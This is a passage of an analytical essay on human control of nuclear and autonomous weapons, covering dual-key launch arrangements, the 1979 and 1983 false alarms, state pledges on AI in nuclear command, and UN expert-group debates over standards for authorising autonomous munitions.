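Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union. Royal Air Force crews operated them, but the nuclear warheads remained in American custody. The two governments agreed in February 1958 to decide jointly on any launch.

They built this agreement into the launch equipment. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The missile stayed on the ground if the British officer refused. If only the American refused, Britain could at most have launched it with an unarmed warhead.

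The twin-key arrangement at the Thor sites, called dual-key because two governments held the keys, looked much like the one in a Minuteman centre. The officers knew no more about conditions at the target than a Minuteman crew does, but they took orders from different governments. The British prime minister and the US president both had to approve an attack, and either could refuse because it was unlawful or unwise. Both officers in a Minuteman centre obey the same president, so the second key does not add a separate judgement about whether to attack.

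The dual-control veto applied to firing the Thor missiles and did not stop either side from preparing them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Royal Air Force brought 59 of the 60 missiles to readiness. A crisis can become more dangerous well before any missile is fired.

When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, Britain had no key to them. Margaret Thatcher's government relied on a long-standing understanding that the two countries would decide jointly on any use of American bases in Britain. Critics wanted a physical key because a promise to consult can fail if there is no time for a telephone call or one side decides not to make it.

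### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to become a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. It held that launch officers did not need to know the answer, but Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

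Hering was asking about the judgement behind an order. His instructors could explain how he would recognise a genuine order, but the codes would look the same whether the president had thought carefully, misread a warning or gone mad.

The Air Force had a serious case. A junior officer underground has little information for judging a nuclear war, and may be wrong to refuse to launch. If the president's orders depended on the private judgement of every crew, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and unelected officers would be deciding national policy. It makes sense to leave the judgement to people with more information, provided that someone higher up does make it, with enough time and the power to say no.

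In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition. A National Security Council policy of 1948 left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order.

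Military officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority, so they may refuse an unlawful one. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president was "fully informed". The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

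Lawyers can also review plans in advance, but this cannot settle the matter entirely. Proportionality depends on the military advantage expected from an attack, which may be very different in a first strike and in retaliation. Civilians may have moved towards the target since the review, or away from it. The four questions therefore fall to different people, with very different evidence:

| Question | Who can answer it | What they have to go on | What they can do |
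|---|---|---|---|
| Is the order genuine? | The launch crews | Sealed codes to compare with the message | Comply or refuse |
| Is the sender entitled? | Officers at the Pentagon; the crews rely on them | The president's personal codes | Decline to pass on an order from anyone else |
| Is the attack lawful? | Planners and lawyers beforehand; senior commanders on the day | The plan and what they know about the war | Advise, propose changes or refuse an unlawful order |
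| Is it wise? | The president | Warning reports and advice | Order, delay or decline the attack |

A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Others need part of that time to detect the attack and carry out a response, so some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. The former CIA director Michael Hayden called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness". The president can wait, since US submarines would probably survive an attack, but may feel strong pressure not to.

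Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last months as president, later said he had told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal power to block a nuclear order, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have obeyed him.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* contrasts past reforms, which aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes, with current proposals to prevent an unwise first strike. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would require a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify that an order for first use is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is lawful. This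 would make a named person responsible for the legal question, but the president could dismiss either official, and neither would have to judge whether the attack was wise.

Both sides of this debate accept that the president would have no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. They disagree about cases where the president has hours or days to decide. In those cases, a second opinion would have little downside, and the argument for speed is much weaker.

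### Two false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, missile crews received an alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft left the ground without the president.

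Senior officers held a conference to assess the threat, while staff contacted the radar and satellite stations directly. The stations had detected no missiles. Within about six minutes, the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

The computer could not distinguish exercise data from real data. The NORAD staff knew that the warning on their screens was a processed summary and that they could check it against the stations' own readings. The check worked because those readings had not passed through the part of the system that had gone wrong.

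No two-person procedure helped to reject the alarm. Several people took part in the conference, but they were judging evidence, not comparing codes as a launch crew does. If the president had believed the warning and ordered retaliation, it would have been a genuine order from an authorised sender, and launch crews could have turned every key correctly.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors.

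He later gave several reasons. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Colleagues studying the satellite images could not see a missile, and ground radar had found nothing, although it was too early for radar to rule out an attack. Investigators eventually traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as missile exhaust.

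Most importantly, the software lacked Petrov's knowledge of how people would start a nuclear war. It could count five launches but could not assess whether anybody would attack with only five. Petrov's reasoning was also fallible. He recalled rating the chances that the attack was real at about even, and if it had been, his report of a false alarm would have deprived the Soviet leadership of minutes that it badly needed. An officer with the power to dismiss a warning can accept a false one or dismiss a real one.

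Petrov did not hold a launch key. Other people were on duty in the bunker, but the judgement was his, and no second person had to approve his report. Popular accounts that give him sole credit for preventing a nuclear war go too far. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources. His superiors might also have rejected the alarm themselves, but they would have had less time to do so, and their own duty officer would have told them that missiles were coming.

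Shared authorisation may have prevented a launch in one well-known case during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo readied, but Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing and whether he formally needed Arkhipov's consent. If the account is right, Arkhipov mattered because he questioned whether war had started, which a second officer who only checked the launch procedure would not have done.

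### Promises of human control

Nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as they adopt AI, but the promises cover different stages. The broadest of the three main American commitments is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers the work of Petrov and the NORAD staff. The governments also promise procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do, which is hard to reconcile with a decision in less than ten minutes.

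On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called it the first step of its kind between the two countries. The wording is narrower than the 2022 wording. Taken literally, it would allow software to produce the warning, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. If that person had no way to question the software, the choice could be a formality.

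Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, adds that AI should not alter how the military validates command messages. Congress thus set out to protect the key turns and the authentication of orders. The quoted principle does not require a human to check the information that leads a president to give an order.

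The Trump administration has kept to the broader promise. In May 2026 it told treaty members that it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also made statements. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits behind these statements, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) also concludes that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

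Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept demands from others. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI could not on its own start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia voted against it, and so did the United States, Britain and France, despite the pledge those three made in 2022. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, as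 WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a wider but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In a separate declaration, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

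The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn part of American policy into a legal prohibition by forbidding the military to use AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 on July 14, 2026. The House passed its own version eight days later, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the committee's bill, a human would still have to decide on a launch, but AI could help choose the targets in the plans put before the president.

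## Standards that states and institutions have proposed

The nuclear-armed states' promises mostly do not specify what the human in control must know or be able to do. For conventional weapons, diplomats have spent about ten years trying to settle this in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and decides by consensus, so a single party can block a phrase. Much of the argument is over wording, such as whether humans must keep "control" or exercise "judgement", and which adjective should precede the chosen word.

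The proposed standards differ in what they would require of the officer in Version A, who approves only the launch of the loitering munition. Suppose again that a school bus stops beside an air-defence vehicle after 40 minutes. A standard might require the officer to know beforehand that buses use the road, to see this bus, or to be able to call off the strike. Most require only some of these things.

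### Meaningful human control

In a November 2013 memorandum for delegates, the group Article 36 listed three elements of what it called "meaningful human control". First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, the effects the weapon will have there, the aims of the mission and why any specific object has been proposed as a target. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive act. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

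The officer in version A can't meet the first requirement, because at launch there is no specific object to explain. The officer in version B could meet it if the screen showed why the software had matched this vehicle to the profile. The 2013 list does not mention stopping an attack that has already begun. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes called for the potential for timely intervention, as well as predictable, reliable and transparent technology.

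A majority of states in the GGE want a legal requirement of meaningful human control, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), by a former member of the US delegation. The United States and others object that the phrase is unsuitable as a binding rule because its meaning varies between states and contexts. They are right if the phrase is left undefined. The philosophers and lawyers who have tried to define it disagree even on whether a human may approve a target that software has selected. But this is a reason to write the definition into the rule, as Article 36 tried to do, and the same objection applies to the American alternative.

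### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The US directive of 2023 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American officials told the GGE in 2018 that they had chosen a flexible word because no single level of judgement suits every context.

The directive's other requirements are more concrete than its best-known phrase. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous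 weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend ships and bases.

An officer who follows these rules will know roughly how the munition behaves and where it tends to fail. The status display will show whether the munition is working, but the officer cannot learn from this whether a bus has arrived. The officer may be able to switch the munition off, but the directive does not require anyone to watch the road and decide when to do so. Version A could therefore satisfy the directive, even over a town, if the department judged an hour without supervision appropriate there.

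The directive is under revision. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to ensure that the forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as quoted by Just Security. The update was due by September 3, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Like the nuclear rules, this aim concerns who gives the order. A weapon could meet it even if nobody in the chain of command knows what the weapon is about to hit.

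Congress may set its own requirements. The House and Senate texts of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the department to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. This phrase establishes who must answer for an attack, but a commander can accept responsibility while knowing little about the attack. The Senate committee's draft also covers supervision, termination and records, which would be easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether a stop command works or a log exists. To check whether a level of judgement was "appropriate", the inspector would have to ask the department that chose it.

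### Britain, China, Russia and the Red Cross

Since 2022 Britain has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. The British delegation explained the reasoning to the GGE in September 2026, according to a transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It said that humans judge whether an attack would be lawful, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and that "measures of control", some governing people and others equipment, then put that judgement into effect.

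So on the British view, a timer that destroys the munition after an hour is a form of control, although no human exercises it at the time. The officer must know enough before launch to judge the expected harm and the military advantage. If buses regularly use the road, a careful officer would have to consider this. The officer need not see this particular bus, and whether they could stop the strike would depend on the measures chosen for that mission.

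China puts the most weight on whether humans can stop the weapon. In a 2018 paper it listed five features of the weapons it wanted to ban: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point while they carry out their task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and said that humans can suspend acceptable ones at any time. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, in which case the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

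Whether the munition counted as acceptable would then depend on its radio link. With a working link, the officer could suspend it at any time, including when the bus stops. But the Chinese formula does not require anyone to tell the officer about the bus, and without that information the power to suspend the munition is of little use.

Russia also describes human control as important. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods this control takes. Because each state would set its own standard, no outsider could show that a state had failed to meet it.

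The ICRC told the GGE that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The officer in version A might be able to do this before launch if the target is in empty desert. In a town where buses come and go, the officer could not anticipate what would be beside the vehicle 40 minutes later, so the ICRC's test would rule out the launch unless someone could limit the effects in another way.

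The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because the ICRC struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A profile that still described the bus as a target would be wrong by the time of the strike.

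The second rule would reduce what an officer needs to know about the target, because an air-defence vehicle remains a military object wherever it goes. But a munition that attacked the vehicle beside the school bus would satisfy the rule, and the attack could still break the law because of the expected harm to the children. The officer therefore still needs current facts about the surroundings, however well the target fits the profile.

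### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS tried to combine these positions in its December 2025 draft, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Delegates had spent part of the previous September's session debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

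The draft was more specific about how states should achieve this. It said a human should assess the legal obligations, and in particular the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. States should also train operators, give them understandable interfaces and take steps against automation bias.

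The draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after 60 minutes would satisfy the clause even if nobody could call it off when the bus arrived after 40. An interface could also be understandable without showing a picture of the target. The draft thus required people to know a fair amount before launch, but hardly required them to see what happened afterwards.

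In March 2026 the United States proposed a different formula, "good faith human judgement and care", which left out the word "control". Good faith concerns honesty, and the officer who has eight seconds and trusts the box on the screen may be entirely honest. "Care" is a further requirement, and one could argue that a careful officer would refuse to decide in eight seconds. But the formula applies only to the officer's conduct in a situation others created. It does not require anyone to give the officer more time, better evidence or a means of stopping the weapon.

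### What the group adopted

By July 2026 the draft had changed again. Paragraph 36, which is unrelated to the group Article 36, required "human judgment and control", though this did not imply constant direct control. A new clause required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This clause had not been in the December draft, and it was removed that September.

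The final session opened on August 31. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, urged states to adopt the July draft or a stronger one and to keep the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed "control and human judgement" instead.

Delegations on both sides thought the new word order changed the meaning. Israel said that "human judgement and control" could lead readers to assume continuous human control over the weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its operating limits and deciding to activate it. Britain supported the new order because human control is only one kind of control. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the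 control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

One proposed phrase, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. The officer in version A would then have needed a way to call off the strike when the bus appeared. Singapore objected that this requirement would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice, because air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. That is a sound objection to requiring a decision on each interception, but it is less convincing for a munition that searches for an hour, during which someone might well have time to act.

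Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum. It pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration and that armed forces already follow them with existing weapons. It joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore a reference to the number of engagements. Canada did not think states were obliged to apply all the measures at once, and thought the choice of measures should depend on context.

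On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft. According to a second United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see predictability and the related terms as agreed terms in IHL, and he had tried to keep them by adding explanations. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned against further deletions. The group adopted its final report in the early hours of September 5, without the four terms. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It also says the text lost references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

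| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgment and control", not necessarily constant or direct | "Control and human judgement" |
| Body of law | International law, in particular IHL | Applicable international law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
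| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Kept | Omitted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required | Omitted |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States to refrain, with narrow exceptions | Kept | Omitted |
| Changes to mission parameters | Significant changes need human intervention | Only a human may make them | Clause kept |

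The lost clause mattered most for what the authoriser knows. Explainability would have given the hurried officer some claim to learn why the software drew the box. Predictability would have helped the commander judge before launch what the munition might mistake for its target. The adopted report instead requires, in the chair's later summary, that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". He had explained on September 3 that ensuring someone understands a weapon is difficult, so the text would ensure that they could. An armed force might meet this requirement with a manual that warns about truck-mounted cranes, even if the officer who launches the munition has never read it.

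According to IANS's summary, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest clause in the December draft concerned a human assessing legal obligations with regard to the weapon's functions. A commander could make that assessment once, before launch, for a whole class of targets. On that reading, the earlier text did not require a human to look at every target, and its dilution is a smaller loss than the newspaper's description suggests.

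According to a United Nations transcript from the last evening, the chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack. Version A clearly fits this description. The description depends on what a weapon can do, so version B may also fit if the munition could attack without waiting for the officer.

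Just before the final meeting, Türkiye stated that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. In its view, the references to control and human judgement did not set a standard beyond existing IHL or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also held that the clause on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised earlier. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Under this interpretation, a state that considered version A lawful before September could continue to do so.

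On November 21, 2026, the convention's Review Conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them.

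### Vague standards and testable ones

Side by side, the formulas differ most in what they would let the authoriser see:

| Formula | What the person must know | What the person must see | What the person must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | The target area, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing each object | Enough information to assess the specific target | The attack must not start without a human act; the 2016 paper adds later intervention |
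| US directive, 2023 | How the weapon works, from training and tests | The weapon's status | Functions that the operator can switch off; the weapon must stop or ask for input if it cannot keep within its limits |
| Britain | The expected effects and the context | Nothing specific in every case | Depends on the measures chosen |
| China, 2022 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | The weapon, at any time |
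| ICRC | The likely effects in the specific attack | Whatever the person needs to anticipate and limit those effects | The effects, through limits and timely deactivation |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | The weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects | An understandable interface | The weapon, unless it can neutralise itself |
| US proposal, March 2026 | Enough to judge honestly and with care | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

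Supporters of the looser formulas reasonably argue that a rule that suits one weapon may be useless or harmful for another, because a gun defending a warship, a torpedo in open water and a drone above a market pose different dangers. If the law required ten seconds of human thought before each interception, an incoming missile might hit the ship first. A fixed maximum area could be too large for a city and needlessly small for a desert. Existing law deals with this variety by using open words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which nobody has replaced with numbers.

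There is also a diplomatic argument for the less exact text, because the GGE works by consensus and pushing for more exact wording might have left it with no text at all. The United States, Russia and China did at least accept the same words about control and human judgement, and a later group can add to them.

But an open standard needs someone other than its user to interpret it. Courts and military lawyers have had decades to work out what "feasible" requires, but far less time with "appropriate levels of human judgement". The institution that wants to use the weapon usually decides whether the level is appropriate. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The more immediate problem for officers is that they cannot practise exercising an appropriate level of judgement in a given context until someone has said what that involves.

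States could meet both concerns by requiring the same questions to be answered in every case, while letting the answers vary with the circumstances. Before a launch, someone would have to set limits on the search and record the reasons. The authoriser would have to receive test results showing which objects the profile wrongly matches as the target. The force would have to show who could stop the weapon, how they would learn of a reason to do so, and whether the stop command had worked in trials. The answers for a naval gun would differ greatly from those for a munition over a town, but an inspector could check both. The ICRC's point that the GGE's measures contain no thresholds supports this approach, because it shows that a duty can be compulsory without requiring the same thing in every case.

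Such a rule would have exposed the problem in version A at the planning stage, because the officer would have had to say that nobody would know if a bus stopped beside the target. That might be acceptable over a desert, but on a road near a school it would be a reason to use version B or not to launch.

Testable rules have weaknesses too. Staff can fill in a form as thoughtlessly as an officer can press "approve", and a complete file may make a bad decision look careful. Armed forces will also keep most of these records secret, so foreign governments would seldom be able to check them. A country's own inspectors, courts and legislators could check them if the rules gave them access. For that reason, the clauses on termination and records in the Senate committee's draft may do more to protect people near a target than adding another qualifier to the word "control" would.

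## How much one authorisation may cover

A launch order for the loitering munition could cover a single vehicle, such as a launcher that a reconnaissance drone filmed under a bridge that morning. It could cover a group that staff have picked out, such as six vehicles parked in an orchard. It could cover a class, such as "air-defence vehicles". Or it could cover anything that matches the target profile within the 25 square kilometres during the hour.

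Authorising attacks on a class of target differs from authorising attacks on whatever matches a target profile when the profile also matches objects outside the class. If the profile for air-defence vehicles also matches truck-mounted cranes, an officer who approves attacks on air-defence vehicles has in practice permitted attacks on the cranes too.

Approving a class also leaves open which object the munition will strike, and where and when. Suppose the officer in version A approves the launch at 14:00, when there are no air-defence vehicles in the area. At 14:20 one drives in from the north and another from the south. The munition is over the southern edge, so it destroys the southern vehicle, which has stopped outside a clinic. The officer set outer limits on the place and time but could not have known which vehicle would be hit, or that it would be beside a clinic. To judge proportionality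 before launch, the officer would have had to estimate the harm at every spot where such a vehicle might stop.

Version B avoids this only if the officer really examines each target. Under the GGE's July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a weapon counted as autonomous even if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". On that view, an officer who spends eight seconds approving each of a hundred boxes has approved a class of target once, and the individual approvals only confirm that decision.

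### Formations and categories

Under the understanding that the GGE's chair put on record, the six vehicles in the orchard are a "specific group of targets", while "air-defence vehicles" is only a category. The GGE's description of autonomous weapons therefore covers a weapon sent to attack air-defence vehicles in general, but not one sent to attack those six.

Norway had given more detailed examples on September 1, in a debate that the United Nations also transcribed. A vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group because the tanks share a place and a time, even if nobody has identified each one. Being an enemy vehicle is only a trait, and doesn't make something a specific target. On this reading, a group may not stay specific for long, because once the convoy scatters into other traffic, a munition sent after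 it is searching for tanks in general.

Bangladesh preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which would require a human to determine each member of the group. The chair replied that this would make the word "group" superfluous, according to the United Nations transcript of August 31. If one of the six vehicles in the orchard were a field ambulance, the chair's wording would let staff identify the formation without examining the ambulance separately, and the munition might then attack it because it resembled the others. Bangladesh's wording seems the better rule for an authorisation because somebody would have to look at every vehicle, and the law protects the ambulance wherever it is parked. France pointed out that a weapon outside the description must still obey IHL, so the chair's wording does not make it lawful to attack the ambulance.

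Under Norway's reading, a weapon sent after three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would count as autonomous even if people had identified each of them individually. This is odd, because an order that names three targets amounts to three separate authorisations. Mexico's proposal to write simply "the specific target or targets" would have handled this case more sensibly.

### Five weapons

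The same distinction separates some familiar weapons:

| Weapon | What the human approves | What the approval leaves open | Time from approval to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a tank that the crew has found | That tank | The exact moment and point of impact | Seconds or minutes |
| Drone that locks on after its operator marks a vehicle | That vehicle | The drone's final path | Seconds or minutes |
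| Naval mine | Any ship whose signature sets it off | Which ship, and when | Possibly months |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Anything that approaches like a missile | Which object, and when | As long as the mode is on |
| Version A | Any match in the area | Which objects, up to four, and where and when | Up to 60 minutes |

The missile and the drone each pursue only a target that a person has chosen. Approval for the drone's attack covers only the marked vehicle, so if the tracker switches from a military lorry to a bus overtaking it, nobody has authorised an attack on the bus. If the drone loses the lorry and searches for another one, it is treating approval to attack one vehicle as approval to attack any vehicle of that class.

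The mine, the gun and version A all attack members of a class, but they are not equally dangerous to civilians. Few civilian objects fly at a warship with the speed and height of a missile, and the gun's crew are on board. A mine in a shipping lane may wait for months among ferries and fishing boats. Czechia asked the GGE not to let its description automatically include air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, because they must react so quickly. Even if the description covers them, a commander can have good reason to approve a class of targets for such a weapon.

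Even a named target can become a poor choice by the time the weapon arrives. A launcher identified under a bridge yesterday may now be parked beside a hospital. Judging whether an approval is still good requires knowing how long ago it was given and what has changed since, as well as who chose the target.

### How an approval goes stale

Ireland told the GGE that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. The chair responded to this "temporal concern" by proposing that a weapon should fall outside the description only if people also determine the "moment of engagement".

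Several states objected that this was impossible even for ordinary weapons. Britain gave mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions as examples, and suggested the wording "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching a missile or torpedo at a moving target can fix the second it will hit. It added that commanders cannot determine the weather or the enemy's actions either, and can only take the expected circumstances into account. Israel argued that the important question is who determines the target, because a human who has picked it has already made the critical judgement.

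Israel's argument works for the identity of the target, since a tank that someone approved at 14:00 is the same tank at 15:00, but not for the surroundings, which also affect whether the attack is proportionate. Singapore's wording allows for changes in the surroundings, because a person can expect traffic on a road without knowing when each car will come.

A simple model shows how quickly the surroundings can change. Suppose an officer checks the strike area, the ground on which the explosion would hurt people, and finds no civilians there. Civilian vehicles then enter it at random, at an average of two per hour. The chance that one arrives in any given second is about 2 in 3,600. For the area to remain undisturbed, every second must pass without an arrival, so the chances of no arrival multiply. Over *t* hours, their product comes very close to exp(−2*t*), and the chance that at least one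 vehicle has arrived is

P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−2*t*)

This gives 15% after 5 minutes, 39% after 15, 63% after 30 and 86% after 60.

If the munition is equally likely to strike at any moment in the hour, the chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived by then averages 57%. If four strikes occur at independent times in four separate places, each clear at launch and with the same level of traffic, the chance that at least one happens after a civilian vehicle has arrived is about 97%.

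The model's most important omission is that vehicles also leave. The 86% is the chance that the officer's picture is out of date, but the chance that a civilian is present at the moment of a strike may be far lower. That chance never reaches 10% if each vehicle stays for three minutes on average, whereas it is 86% after an hour if the vehicles do not leave.

Real traffic is also less random than this. Buses arrive when school ends, and families fleeing a bombardment may come in one long column, so an average of two vehicles an hour can include a quiet morning and a crowded afternoon. In wartime the officer may not know the average rate. The model also leaves out changes to the target, which may drive away or whose crew may want to surrender. A single civilian car does not necessarily make the attack unlawful, because proportionality weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

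For these reasons the percentages would be poor forecasts for a particular road. The model is more useful for showing that the effect of time depends on the rate of change. On a desert track with one civilian vehicle every two days, the chance of an arrival within an hour is 2%, but over a month at least one arrival is almost certain. An hour may therefore be a cautious limit in the desert but a reckless one in a town, and a mine, which stays active for much longer, can endanger civilians even in quiet waters.

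### Limits set in advance

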